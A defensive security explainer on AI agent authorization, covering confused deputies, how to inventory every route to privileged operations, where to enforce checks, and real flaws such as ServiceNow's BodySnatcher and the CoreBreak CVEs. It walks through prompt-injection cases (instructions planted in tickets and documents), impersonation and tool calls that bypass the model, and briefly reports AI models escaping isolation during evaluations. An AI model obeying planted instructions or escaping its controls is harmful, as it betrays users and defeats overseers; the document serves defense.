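# Internal tool APIs that bypass an AI agent's access controls, and how to authenticate every internal call

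## How an agent's request reaches internal services

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model produces only text, so it acts by writing a request in a fixed format that names an operation and the values to use. The software then performs the operation and returns the result. An operation that the agent can call this way, such as looking up an order or changing the email address on an account, is called a tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. The count covers only public repositories.

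A tool is often a thin wrapper around an internal service that does the work. The tool reaches that service at an internal endpoint, a network address or function that only the organisation's own software should call. To restrict the agent, the organisation puts a policy layer around the agent, made up of rules and filters that decide which tool calls it may make. If the organisation enforces its access rules only in that layer, the internal endpoint carries out every call it receives, including calls that bypass the layer and are never checked against the rules.

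An access decision has two parts, authentication and authorization, which people often confuse. Authentication establishes which principal is making a call. A principal is any person, agent or service whose identity the decision depends on. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. Authorization decides whether that principal may perform the requested operation on the requested object. For example, after a correct password authenticates Ana, the service must still check whether the account she wants to change is hers.

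An agent system has more principals than an ordinary website. Surapani and colleagues count five layers: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tool endpoints. In their scheme, the authority for an action has to trace back to something the human delegated. A model's choice to call a tool is only a proposal, and another component has to authorize it.

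### The shop and its support agent

A fictional online shop uses an agent to help its customers. A customer types a message into a chat page, which passes it to the agent runtime, the software that runs the model and acts on its output. When the model outputs a tool call, the runtime sends it to a tool gateway, which contains the shop's policy layer. The gateway calls the account service, which keeps the customer records, and the account service calls the mail service, which sends notices. Each call from one component to the next is a hop, so a request crosses four hops from the chat page to the mail service.

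Most of the agent's tools do little harm when they go wrong. The sensitive one changes an account's recovery email. The shop sends password-reset links to that address, so whoever controls it can take over the account.

Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* reports that in June 2026, attackers took over more than twenty thousand Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support assistant to attach their own email addresses to other people's accounts. A separate part of Meta's system should have verified that the email belonged to the account, but that check never ran.

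### What a token carries

When Ana signs in to the shop, the sign-in system gives the chat page a token, a short piece of data that represents her permission. Most such tokens are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard on the subject, defines a bearer token as one that any party who has it can use without proving possession of a cryptographic key, much as anyone holding a cloakroom ticket can collect the coat.

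Because anyone holding a token can use it, the issuer has to limit where, for what and for how long it works. The audience field names the service that should accept the token. Without that field, an attacker can take a token intended for one server and present it to another that wrongly accepts it, which Jones and Hardt call token redirect. The field helps only if the receiving service checks it, and the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns of tool servers that don't and accept tokens from unrelated services. The scope lists the operations that the token permits. The token also has an expiry time, which Jones and Hardt recommend setting at an hour or less, so that a leaked token soon stops working.

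Ana's token identifies her as the customer. Its audience is the tool gateway, and its scope covers reading orders and changing a recovery email.

The scope permits changing a recovery email but does not specify whose. Surapani and colleagues point to the same limit in a scope for sending email, which does not record the recipient or the task that justified the message. The gateway therefore has to compare the account in the call with the customer in the token, as well as confirm that the token is genuine and the operation is on the list.

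### One permitted request, hop by hop

Ana has lost access to an old mailbox and asks the agent to change her recovery email. The chat page sends her message and her token to the runtime. The runtime passes the message to the model but withholds the token, because text in a model's input can end up in its output. The model then writes a call to change the recovery email, with Ana's account number and the new address as arguments.

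At this point the call has lost something. A direct request from Ana's browser would have carried her identity along with it. A sentence in a chat carries none, as Stack Overflow observes, and neither does a call that a model has composed from sentences. The runtime therefore attaches Ana's token before sending the call to the gateway. The gateway checks the token's issuer, audience, scope and expiry, looks up who owns the account, finds that it is Ana, and lets the call through. (A careful shop would also demand a step-up check, fresh proof that Ana herself is asking, before a change as serious as this.)

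The gateway then calls the account service. It correctly doesn't forward Ana's token, since the token's audience is the gateway, but the shop's engineers haven't set it up to send anything in the token's place. The account service receives an account number and an address, writes the new address into the record, and calls the mail service to send a notice.

| Component | What it receives | What that establishes about the user |
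|---|---|---|
| Chat page | Ana's password and her message | Ana has signed in |
| Agent runtime | Her message and her token | The conversation belongs to Ana's session; the model sees only the conversation |
| Tool gateway | The proposed call and her token | Ana is the requester, and she owns the account |
| Account service | An account number and a new address | Nothing about the requester, only that the call came from an internal machine |
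| Mail service | An address and the text of a notice | Nothing about the requester |

The outcome was right, but the service that changed the record received the least information about who wanted the change. Surapani and colleagues describe this as a general pattern in chains of delegation. A main agent summarises the user's task, a sub-agent gets a partial description, and the final call carries a credential that identifies the runtime but not the user. The shop's chain is worse because its final call does not identify the runtime either.

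### The same call without the gateway

Ben, another customer, signs in as himself and asks the agent to change the recovery email on Ana's account, plausibly claiming to be her husband. If the model accepts the claim and writes the call, the runtime attaches Ben's token. The gateway compares Ben with the account's owner and refuses the call, so the policy layer prevents the change even though the model was deceived.

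The same call could instead reach the account service from elsewhere on the internal network, such as a reporting server, a test machine nobody switched off, or another agent that the marketing team runs. The account service checks only that a call comes from an internal address, so it would change Ana's record. The gateway's refusal wouldn't prevent this because the call never passes through the gateway.

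Persuading a model to make a bad call and reaching a tool without going through the policy layer are separate problems, though either can give Ben control of Ana's account. A call the model was persuaded to make still goes through the gateway, which can block it if it checks identity and ownership, however convincing the conversation was. A bypass avoids the gateway, so it can work even when the model behaves well or isn't involved at all.

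Persuasion has had more attention, and there is good evidence that it works. It often takes the form of prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions planted in text it reads, such as an email or a web page. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) summarises tests on 27 models in which the planted text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models suited to high-volume work attempted the forbidden call in 60% of trials on average, against 19% for fifteen flagship models. The tests ran in a sandbox that blocked real effects, and results varied widely between models, with some flagships scoring badly.

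Giving the model stricter instructions is a poor way to limit access. The security company Quarkslab built a mock medical assistant whose tool returned the records of any patient the model named. Adding an instruction that limited the model to the logged-in patient stopped a direct request for someone else's file, but the same request succeeded when Quarkslab hid it in a document for the assistant to read. Quarkslab fixed the flaw by making the tool check that the requested patient matched the user of the current session. Training models to resist such hidden text lowers the rate of bad calls. Surapani and colleagues value this training as a first filter but do not accept it as the access control itself, because it cannot guarantee that the model will comply with the limits.

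Many agent systems lack even the gateway's check. Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, three popular software packages for building agents. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default they don't check whether a particular call with particular values is allowed before running it. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests how models handle authorization, found a similar gap in four open-source runtimes, which let the model decide whether a call is allowed without giving it the information it needs.

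The shop is ahead of these systems because its gateway authorizes each call, but it is still exposed. It lacks complete mediation, the old security principle that every access must pass a check, and improving the gateway's rules won't fix this while the account service accepts requests from other callers.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when it uses its own authority to do something its requester has no right to do. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Engineers gave the compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record statistics about its use. The company's billing file was in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing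 file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing data.

The user could not write to that file directly, but the compiler could, and it had no way to indicate whether it was using its own permission or the user's. Hardy described it as running with "authority stemming from two sources".

Hardy then considers the obvious repairs and finds them all unsatisfying. The compiler could reject output files in other directories, but users had good reasons to put output there. It could check for the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files and might gain more. The code was correct until somebody gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose, and finding the fault would have meant examining every place where the compiler wrote a file. Tymshare added a way for the compiler to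 select one of its two authorities explicitly, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy prefers capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. A user without a capability for the billing file could not give the compiler one to write to.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) states the condition compactly for agents. Let R be the set of permitted pairs, each consisting of a principal and a resource that it may access. An agent becomes a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for which

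(user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee is properly authenticated but has no right to access the personnel database. The agent has that right for its administrative work, so it answers the question.

The condition can hold even when the deputy is not an agent. On the bypass route, the deputy is the account service, an ordinary program with no language model in it. Ben has no permission for Ana's record, but the account service has permission for every record and uses it for whoever connects. Like the file name in Hardy's story, the account number in the call identifies a record but carries no permission to change it. The service uses its own permission to make the change.

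Agents make the old problem harder in some ways. Surapani and colleagues note that the component deciding what to do is now probabilistic and depends on its prompt, that the authority behind a request is spread over people, runtimes and services, and that a hostile request can arrive inside a document instead of as a recognisable call.

### Trust by network location

The account service's rule is crude but made some sense. An internal address is fair evidence of a legitimate call if outsiders cannot reach the internal network and every machine on it runs programs that the shop's engineers wrote for fixed purposes.

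*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), NIST's guide to designing networks without assuming that internal requests are safe, holds a request from inside the network to the same security requirements as a request from anywhere else. Otherwise, an attacker who gets past the perimeter can move from machine to machine with little in the way. The guide compares this to an airport where passengers pass one security checkpoint and then mingle freely in the boarding area, all of them trusted. The checkpoint cannot apply rules beyond the place where it stands. In the shop, the gateway checks requests on only one route into the internal network, and the account service trusts every request from inside that network.

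An agent makes network location a still weaker reason to trust a call, even when nobody has broken in. The agent has a legitimate internal address, but it chooses its calls while it runs, so no engineer has reviewed them in advance, and it bases those choices partly on text from customers, emails and web pages. If one of its tools can run code or fetch arbitrary addresses, the agent may be able to reach far more endpoints than its list of tools suggests. The source address of a call then shows which machine sent it but very little about whose instructions led to it. A workload identity, a credential that identifies a running service, would at least let the account service distinguish the gateway from a forgotten test machine, though it would not identify Ana.

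AI models can also threaten internal boundaries. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, OpenAI models bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

Official guidance for agents is unfinished. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how zero-trust principles can apply to agent authorization and how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action. The comment period ended on 2 April 2026. The NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, has summarized the replies on its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*,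 and still accepts feedback. A team building a support agent today has to adapt older guidance, and to do that it first needs to know which machines can call the account service.

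## Finding every route to a privileged operation

The danger comes from callers nobody had in mind, so the agent's tool list is a poor place to start, even though it is short and somebody already maintains it. The list records only what the shop meant the agent to do. The reporting server, the forgotten test machine and the marketing team's agent can also reach the account service, but the support agent's list has no entry for them.

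A useful inventory starts from privilege-changing operations, which alter who can do what, and works back to every program that can trigger them.

Few organisations can find every route to a privileged operation from their existing records. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of endpoints through which one program calls another. Chandramouli and Butcher (2025) warn in *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems*, a NIST publication, that most organisations have gaps in their lists of APIs, even when they otherwise manage inventories well. Separate teams build APIs without telling each other, and companies inherit more in mergers. Developers create "shadow" APIs for debugging or testing, often without a security review. "Zombie" APIs stay switched on after a newer system has replaced them, because some callers never moved over or the team responsible no longer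 exists.

### The procedure

1. List the operations that change privileges, including the indirect ones. Changing a recovery email is one of these, although it doesn't look like granting access. A general operation such as "create a record" belongs on the list if one of the tables it can write to holds role assignments. So does any operation that starts another agent.
2. For each operation, find the code that makes the change, then every endpoint, function and queue that leads to that code.
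3. For each of those entrances, find every caller, then the callers of those callers. Stop only at a person, a timer or an outside system.
4. Go through the kinds of route that people tend to forget, described below, and look for each one deliberately.
5. For each route, write down who is authenticated, by what credential, which component decides whether to allow the call, and what the service at the end assumes somebody has already checked.
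6. Give each entry an owner and repeat the search on a schedule. Chandramouli and Butcher also want the inventory to hold runtime facts, such as which machines serve an API, how much traffic it gets and whether its policies are in force.

The fourth answer in step 5 usually exposes the problem. Engineers can often name a credential, but they have to think harder about what a service assumes. An accurate entry for the account service would be "assumes that every internal caller has already checked the customer", but only the gateway does this check.

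### Routes that people forget

The search starts with older APIs, because they usually still run after they have been replaced. If the new version of an endpoint requires a token but the old version still works without one, an agent can avoid the check by calling the old version.

Message queues are harder to spot. One program leaves a message in a queue and another picks it up later, so the sender never calls the receiver directly. If several programs can write to the queue, a check in one of them doesn't cover messages from the others. Adapters, which convert requests from one format to another and pass them on, raise the same problem. An adapter may check its own callers, but a program that already uses the second format can bypass it.

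Administrative and batch endpoints often have broad powers and no associated user. Chandramouli and Butcher, whose rule is that every request must carry a user's identity, give the example of a nightly job that accesses many people's data. The services it calls need an exception to that rule, and each exception is another chance to get authorization wrong. Chandramouli and Butcher also treat a spreadsheet-style file sent by file transfer as an API, and a nightly import of such a file can grant roles as effectively as a web request.

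An agent can reach privileged operations through other agents, so an inventory of its reach includes the tools of every agent it can call. ServiceNow's cloud platform, on which large companies run IT support and other internal workflows, has Now Assist agents that can hand tasks to one another. The security company AppOmni found that agents published to the same channel were grouped into one team by default and could discover each other, often without the customer realising. In one test, AppOmni's researcher Aaron Costello used an account that could file support tickets but not read other people's, and planted instructions in a ticket. When an administrator ran an agent that sorted tickets, it read the instructions and called a second agent that could edit records. The second agent copied a restricted ticket's contents to where Costello's account could read them. ServiceNow told AppOmni that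 the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation.

Finally, the inventory should list every active agent, including any not assigned to a channel, such as a chat page or a Slack workspace. Teams tend to assume that these agents are harmless, but an agent may still run when nobody uses it.

### What each source of evidence misses

Engineers can look for callers in source code, gateway logs, network flow records and service mesh data. They need more than one of these sources because each misses different callers.

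Code search can find a route nobody has used yet, which no log can do, but it has measurable gaps. In *Comparison of Static Analysis Architecture Recovery Tools for Microservice Applications*, Schneider, Bakhtin and colleagues (2024) found 13 tools that reconstruct a system's structure from its code and got nine of them running on 17 open-source Java applications. They scored the results against diagrams drawn and verified by hand, using F1, which combines the share of reported items that are real with the share of real items that the tool reports; a perfect score is 1. The best single tool reached 0.86, and a combination of four reached 0.91. These scores are good, but the largest applications had only 17 components, and a company may run hundreds. Schneider and colleagues also note that connections, which this inventory needs, are harder to detect than components because they may run through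 queues or a service registry instead of a direct call.

Code search does worst where a program decides what to call while it is running. *Where Call Graphs Fall Short* (2026) compared the calls that analysis tools predicted for Android apps with calls recorded while the apps ran. Two of the tools, FlowDroid and MaMaDroid, captured on average 53% of the recorded calls in test apps that used reflection, where a program picks a function by name at run time. They captured 60% in apps built around parallel threads. Some of the missing calls led to sensitive operations, such as sending text messages. Two other tools, Gator and NatiDroid, averaged 98% across the whole benchmark. The study covered phone apps rather than internal services, but an agent runtime that looks up a function from a name the model has written works in much the same way as reflection. A search also can't cover code that isn't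 in the repository, such as a vendor's product or an old build on a test machine.

Gateway logs give the most detail because the gateway handles the operation, the account number and the customer's token together. But they contain only the traffic that went through the gateway, and Chandramouli and Butcher observe that internal callers often use an internal API directly. The logs are most useful for comparing the gateway's count of operations with the service's own count. If the account service recorded 900 email changes last month and the gateway forwarded 870, the engineers know to look for another route that accounts for the remaining 30.

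Flow records cover those direct calls. A cloud provider or network device writes one for each stream of traffic between two machines. According to AWS's *Flow log records*, the default record covers a short time window and identifies the flow by its 5-tuple (the source and destination addresses, the two port numbers and the protocol). Such a record can show that the reporting server contacted the account service at two in the morning, but not whether the server counted orders or changed Ana's email, or on whose behalf it acted.

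Even the list of connections is incomplete. According to AWS's *Flow log limitations*, the service may skip some records when it runs short of capacity, and it never logs certain kinds of traffic, including some between load balancers and the private endpoints behind them. When traffic passes through an intermediary, the default fields can contain the intermediary's address instead of the original one. The logs also have no record of connections that nobody has opened.

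A service mesh can record the calling service's identity and the endpoint it requested, which a flow record can't. It places a small proxy, called a sidecar, next to each service and sends the service's traffic through it. But a mesh covers only the services that belong to it, and not all of their traffic. Istio is a widely used mesh, and its *Security Best Practices* lists what the sidecars don't capture: anything sent over UDP, a common alternative to TCP, and anything on ports that an administrator has excluded. A service can also deliberately bypass its sidecar when it makes calls. By default, Istio runs in a permissive mode that accepts unencrypted calls from programs outside the mesh, so a forgotten test machine can call a service without presenting any identity.

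Two newer methods help with queues and undocumented links. Tracing tags a request and follows it from service to service. *Evaluating Asynchronous Semantics in Trace-Discovered Resilience Models* (2025) used tracing to map a 16-service demonstration shop, linking two services whenever one called the other or consumed a message the other had sent, and flagging the links that passed through a message queue. *Zero-Instrumentation Dependency Discovery for Guided Microservice Migration Using eBPF* (2026) watched connections from inside the operating system and recovered 32 links among 20 services in three minutes, without reading any configuration. The researchers built the test system themselves and sent every service steady traffic. They acknowledge that they have no evidence about code paths that run rarely or only under special conditions.

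Privileged operations are often on rarely used paths. An emergency password reset or a year-end import may run only once a year, so weeks without a call don't prove that a route doesn't exist. The engineers should therefore also read the firewall rules and the permissions on each queue, which show who could make a call even if they never have. They should treat a caller found in only one source as real until somebody explains it.

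### The ServiceNow flaw

A flaw in ServiceNow's platform left one of two routes to the same operation without a proper check. Costello found the flaw, CVE-2025-12420, in October 2025, and AppOmni named it BodySnatcher.

The older route began with ServiceNow's Virtual Agent API, which lets employees use the Virtual Agent chatbot from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow. The chatbot follows fixed workflows, such as filing a ticket or resetting a password. Each outside connection has a configuration record, called a provider, that sets how ServiceNow authenticates the connection and matches the person chatting to a ServiceNow account.

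ServiceNow later added AI agents through an application called Now Assist AI Agents. It also added an interface that let outside agents send them work, and this one required a ServiceNow login. The interface converted each request into the Virtual Agent API's format and put it in the Virtual Agent's queue, where an internal workflow picked it up and ran the requested agent. A request sent through the older Virtual Agent API could start the same workflow.

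The application came with new providers for the older API. These authenticated the calling software with a fixed secret that was the same for every ServiceNow customer, then identified the user by email address alone. A caller who had the secret and supplied an administrator's email address could act as that administrator for the rest of the conversation, without a password or a second proof of identity.

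| Question for the inventory | Agent-to-agent interface | Older Virtual Agent API |
|---|---|---|
| Who is authenticated? | A user with a ServiceNow account | The calling software only; the user is whoever the caller names |
| By what credential? | A ServiceNow login | A secret shared across customers, plus an email address |
| Which component decides? | The platform, from that user's permissions | The platform, from the named user's permissions |
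| What does the workflow assume? | The interface has established who the user is | The same |

According to AppOmni, the platform checked that the calling user had the necessary rights before running an agent, but on the older route it looked up the rights of the person whose email address it had received. Chandramouli and Butcher class this as incorrect authorization, in which a service makes the right kind of check against the wrong identity. Reviewers can easily overlook the flaw because the workflow's code contains a permission check.

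Neither weakness had looked very serious before agents were involved. AppOmni judged that impersonation alone let an attacker do little more than send a phishing message to a human support worker, without seeing the reply. With agents, an attacker could use impersonation to take over the platform. ServiceNow supplied every customer with an example agent that could create records in any table, and Costello demonstrated that an outsider could use it to create an account with full administrator rights. The agent asked for confirmation but accepted the answer from the same conversation.

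Costello also found that an active agent could run without being deployed to a channel, provided the calling user had the right permissions. Customers had generally believed that, outside testing, an agent could run only after someone deployed it to a channel with the Now Assist feature switched on.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow acknowledged it the same day. On 30 October, ServiceNow repaired most of the systems it hosts and provided patches to partners and to customers who run the software themselves, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. The public record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), appeared on 12 January 2026. ServiceNow said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the repair, and on 14 January the US cybersecurity agency CISA also listed no known exploitation.

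According to AppOmni, the flaw affected Now Assist AI Agents versions 5.0.24 to 5.1.17 and 5.2.0 to 5.2.18, and Virtual Agent API versions up to 3.15.1 and 4.0.0 to 4.0.3. MITRE's record starts the first range at 5.0.26. The sources agree that the earliest fixed versions are 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 for the agents application, and 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 for the API.

ServiceNow scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 under version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) lists a score of 9.8 from the US National Vulnerability Database, which used the older version 3.1. Both scores are in the critical range.

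As AppOmni describes it, ServiceNow's immediate response was to replace the providers' credentials and remove the powerful example agent. That broke the demonstrated attack. AppOmni calls these "point-in-time fixes", because the same configuration choices could survive in a customer's own code or in products from other companies. It leaves customers with three jobs:

- Require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a code from an app, whenever a provider links an outside person to an account. Changing the setting isn't enough, because the provider's linking script must also issue the challenge and check the answer.
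- Review new agents before they go into production, since a customer can build one as powerful as the agent that ServiceNow removed.
- Find and switch off agents that nobody uses. ServiceNow's administration tools flag active agents that have been idle for more than 90 days.

AppOmni sells a monitoring product for ServiceNow agents, so it has a commercial interest in the remaining work, but its advice follows from the flaw. Requiring a second proof of identity would have stopped the impersonation even if the secret had leaked. Switching off idle agents limits what the next impersonator can do.

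The attack would have been hard to discover from logs. Costello told TechInformed that the conversation logs don't show whether somebody has impersonated the user who started a conversation, so they would show the administrator asking for the new account. Costello suggests comparing the network address in the transaction logs with the one the administrator normally uses.

An inventory could have found the route earlier. A reviewer who started from the operation "run an agent" would have traced it back to the workflow, then to the workflow's queue, and then asked what else can put a request there. A reviewer who started from the agent-to-agent interface would have seen that it required a login and moved on.

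### The shop's inventory

The shop's engineers list six operations that change privileges. The account service performs four of them: changing a recovery email, setting a new password, removing the second sign-in step and merging two customer accounts. A separate staff directory handles the other two, creating a staff account and granting a staff role. The directory's ordinary endpoint is better protected than the account service because it requires an authorised staff member's own sign-in for each request.

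They then look for callers. Code search finds the tool gateway and the marketing agent, which looks up customers through an old API on the account service. No current code mentions the test machine, and only the flow records show that it contacts the account service every few minutes. Everybody knew that the reporting server read from the account service, but the permissions on a message queue show that the server also writes to that queue. Each night it copies a personnel file into the queue, and the staff directory creates accounts and grants roles from whatever the queue contains.

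That last route is the most worrying one in the inventory. The queue authenticates the reporting server with a password, but no component checks whether a particular role change is allowed. The staff directory treats every line of the file as approved by the personnel department.

In the table below, a pair has a check if some component on the route tests whether the requester may perform the operation on that account or refuses the call outright. An internal address or a queue password doesn't count as a check.

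| Operation | Tool gateway, for the support agent | Marketing agent | Reporting server | Test machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a recovery email | Gateway checks token and owner | NO CHECK | NO CHECK | NO CHECK |
| Set a new password | Gateway refuses: no such tool | NO CHECK | NO CHECK | NO CHECK |
| Remove the second sign-in step | Gateway refuses: no such tool | NO CHECK | NO CHECK | NO CHECK |
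| Merge two customer accounts | Gateway refuses: no such tool | NO CHECK | NO CHECK | NO CHECK |
| Create a staff account | Gateway refuses: no such tool | Directory requires staff sign-in | NO CHECK (queue) | Directory requires staff sign-in |
| Grant a staff role | Gateway refuses: no such tool | Directory requires staff sign-in | NO CHECK (queue) | Directory requires staff sign-in |

Fourteen of the 24 pairs lack a check, and none of them is in the support agent's column. A reviewer working from that agent's tool list would have examined only the recovery email cell at the top left, and passed it.

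The cells show what each service would accept, whether or not anyone has tried it. The marketing agent has no tool for setting passwords and has never set one, but it can connect to a service that would accept its request to set one. Its cell stays marked until a test shows that the service rejects the call.

Twelve of the gaps exist because the account service trusts internal addresses, and the other two come from the queue. The gateway's column has no gaps, but the gateway's check is the only one on the route to the four customer operations. If an engineer misconfigures the gateway, the account service will be as open to the support agent as it already is to the test machine.

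## Placing the access check where no route can avoid it

Twelve of the fourteen gaps in the shop's inventory lead straight to the account service, which checks only that a call comes from an internal address. The principle of complete mediation rules out this kind of gap. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines it as checking every access to every object for authority. Internal callers, nightly jobs and emergency repairs therefore get no exception. The shop's forgotten test machine opens a path around the intended limits, and the paper warns that even systems built with security in mind contain flaws that do this.

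To apply the principle, the engineers have to choose among five candidates for the enforcement point, the place in the software where a component allows or refuses a call.

### Five enforcement points

| Enforcement point | What it can see | Routes that avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | The conversation and the tool descriptions, with no proof of who is asking | Any call the model didn't write, and any call that somebody persuades it to write |
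| Agent runtime | The session, the customer's token and the model's output | Calls from any other program |
| Tool gateway | The agent, the tool, the arguments and the customer's token | Direct calls to the service, message queues, tools connected without the gateway |
| Proxy beside each service | The calling service, the endpoint and any token in the request | Queue messages, traffic the proxy doesn't capture, direct access to the database |
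| Service that owns the data | The record, its owner and its current state, but the customer only if the caller passes on proof | Direct access to the database, and code inside the service that skips the check |

Instructions can make bad calls rarer, but even if the model doesn't write a call, another program can still make it.

Unlike anything behind it, the runtime receives the model's output directly, so it can confirm that the model wrote a particular call, whereas the gateway receives only a well-formed request that could have come from elsewhere. But a runtime covers only its own agents. The marketing team's agent may have a separate runtime, and the reporting server has none.

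Gateway policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's cloud service for running agents, can specify which actions a caller may use, under what conditions and with which arguments, according to AWS's *Security and access controls*. These policies cover only the tools connected through the gateway. AWS also lets developers connect an agent directly to a tool server, which it suggests for servers that are already secure. Each direct connection bypasses the gateway, and a developer can add one with a few lines of configuration.

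A proxy beside the account service, like the service-mesh sidecars described earlier, would also cover calls from the reporting server and the test machine, and it could refuse any caller not on a list. It could identify a request from the gateway to change a recovery email, but without access to the customer database it couldn't check whether the account belongs to Ana. A proxy beside the staff directory would not receive incoming requests to grant a role, because the directory collects its own messages from a queue and the proxy would handle only the outgoing connection.

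All of these routes end at the service that owns the data, but the check has to be in the right part of that service. If the staff directory's engineers put it in the code that handles web requests, the code that reads the queue can still call the function that grants roles. The check belongs in that function, or immediately before it on every path. In their glossary, Saltzer and Schroeder call the result a protected subsystem, meaning that other programs can reach the data only through the subsystem's own procedures, and can call those only at designated entry points. For the account service, this means that no other program should hold a password for its database.

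### CoreBreak: tools that ran without the model

At the Black Hat USA security conference in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented CoreBreak, a group of flaws in agent software from Amazon, Google and Vercel. In each product, a tool could run without proof that the model had requested it, so an attacker did not need to persuade the model. As trackr.live's *CoreBreak* points out, safeguards attached to the model, such as input filters and careful instructions, had no effect on calls that bypassed it.

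Amazon's flaw was in the AgentCore harness, a ready-made runtime that customers configure with their own tools. The harness didn't check that a tool call had come from the model, so it could run one that a caller had supplied. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), the caller had to be authenticated and could run only the tools on that harness. Amazon's fix rejects caller-supplied tool calls before the request reaches the agent.

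Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) can pause before a sensitive tool runs and wait for a person to confirm. NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026) reports that ADK didn't check whether the tool belonged to the agent, whether it needed confirmation, or whether the confirmed details matched the original call. Someone who could alter the session history could therefore forge a confirmation, so until the flaw was fixed, a recorded approval didn't prove that the person had approved the action that ran.

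Vercel's two flaws were in adapters that connect its AI SDK, a kit for building AI applications, to the coding agents Codex and OpenCode. These agents work in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and send requests to a relay that runs tools outside it. The relay accepted requests based on which program appeared to be sending them, so other code in the sandbox, such as a malicious dependency, could use tools that looked up secrets or deployed software. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail*, the Codex relay now requires a short-lived, single-use authorization that matches the tool name and input in a request observed from the model. Other runtimes could copy this design because it ties each tool run to one request.

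| Product and flaw | What an attacker needed | Severity, out of 10 | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore harness, CVE-2026-18830 | Authenticated access to a harness with at least one tool | 8.6 | Amazon repaired the service by 31 July; customers need do nothing |
| Google ADK for Python, CVE-2026-18236 | A way to insert or alter events in the session history | 9.3 | Version 2.5.0, released 16 July |
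| Vercel Codex adapter, CVE-2026-64650 | Linux, an active session with tools outside the sandbox, and untrusted code inside it | 6.3 | Version 1.0.29, released 10 July |
| Vercel OpenCode adapter, CVE-2026-64651 | The same | 6.3 | Version 1.0.28, released 10 July |

The scores use version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Google scored its own flaw and assumed that the attacker needed no privileges. trackr.live notes that whether this holds for a given product depends on how its developers exposed the session history. *CVE-2026-64651* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), also rates the OpenCode flaw as medium. NVD's description of the Codex flaw gives the name of the OpenCode package, so a team using either adapter should check both version numbers.

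trackr.live found no public evidence that anyone has used any of these four flaws in an attack, but Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-61722 · Npm · @Ai-Sdk/Harness-Opencode* reports real incidents involving the Codex flaw. A team that ran the old Codex adapter on untrusted code should update it and also look for misuse. trackr.live recommends searching for one sign of misuse, a tool run with no model call earlier in the same turn. The search needs complete records, because a missing record of a model call makes an ordinary tool run look like an attack.

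#### Strands

Amazon also publishes Strands Agents, an open-source kit for building agents, which did not get the same repair. In its Python version, an agent can run a tool call from its message history without consulting the model. This is a deliberate feature that lets an agent resume interrupted work, and it is safe as long as the history contains only messages that the software produced. trackr.live reported in early August that Strands had no CVE of its own for this behaviour and no patched release.

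Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* makes the application responsible for keeping untrusted content out of the history. The most reliable way to do this is to build the history only from records the application wrote. An application that has to accept history from its callers can remove the tool calls at the end, which closes the direct route to the tools. In both versions of the kit, however, a forged tool result elsewhere in the history can still mislead the model.

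Amazon's fix to the harness doesn't protect teams that run their own agent code on the plain AgentCore Runtime. According to AWS's documentation in late November 2026, these teams still had to check the input themselves. Anyone using the Python version of Strands should assume the behaviour remains unless their version's release notes describe a change.

#### What the repairs leave open

A repaired runtime confirms that the model asked for a tool, but not that the customer is allowed to use it. AWS warns that anyone who passes the harness's sign-in check can reach every tool on that harness, and leaves the AWS customer to decide who should be able to sign in.

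Suppose Ben finds a similar flaw in the shop's runtime and submits a call to change Ana's recovery email. The gateway's ownership check blocks it, as before, because that check sits behind the runtime and works even when the runtime's own check is missing. If Ben names his own account, the call succeeds but skips any steps the shop told the model to take first, such as asking whether he still has access to his old mailbox, so the shop shouldn't leave compulsory steps to the model.

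### The argument over gateways

A central gateway appeals to engineers largely because they only have to build it once. They write the rules in one place, and a change applies to every tool at once. One log holds every call the agents sent through the gateway, including those it refused, which saves a lot of time after an incident. Old services don't need to change, which may be the deciding reason to use a gateway for a vendor's product whose code the engineers can't edit.

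A gateway can also detect patterns that no single service would. If the support agent looks up forty customers in a minute and then changes a recovery email, the account service may receive only an ordinary email change request, because another service handled the lookups.

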